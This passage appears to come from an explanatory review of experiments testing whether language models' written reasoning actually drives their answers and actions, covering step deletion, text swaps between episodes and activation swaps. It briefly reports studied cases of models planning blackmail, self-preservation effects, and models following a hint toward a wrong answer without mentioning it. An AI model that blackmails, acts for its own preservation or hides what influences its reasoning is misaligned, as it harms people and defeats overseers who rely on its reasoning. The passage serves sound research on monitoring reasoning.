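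The method itself partly produces the result for plans. The method keeps only runs where the idea never returns, and a run that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the cause. The result for self-preservation is more informative because the same selection could have produced an effect but did not.

The choice of method may matter less for ranking reasoning steps by importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared deleting a step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its activations with an average over other contexts. The outcomes were highly correlated, although deletion and filler generally disturbed the network's later activations more. The study altered only one step at a time, so the remaining steps may have compensated for the change under every method.

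Testers can also swap text between episodes. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which it chose that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The text carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, so deleting every mention of some information may not remove the information.

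Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, swapped reasoning between decisions in a small grid world. At each step the agent saw the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four moves. The researchers paired the grid from one decision (the recipient) with part of the reasoning from another (the donor) that had led to a different move, which gave 396 mismatched pairs. The agent gave the donor's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the recipient's original move 0.13 to 0.17. This held whether they used the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the donor's reasoning.

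The model was clearly sensitive to the reasoning text, but in these pairs the reasoning may describe the agent in one place while the grid shows it in another. As with the wall-following agent, the test therefore shows only which source the model follows when the two conflict.

Okcu and colleagues also swapped the internal activity for the last 12 tokens, or word pieces, of the reasoning. Even at the best layer, the model then chose the donor's move in only 20.8% of pairs. One likely reason is that the rest of the recipient's reasoning was still in the context window, so later layers could still use it. They therefore do not conclude that the model ignores the information in those 12 tokens.
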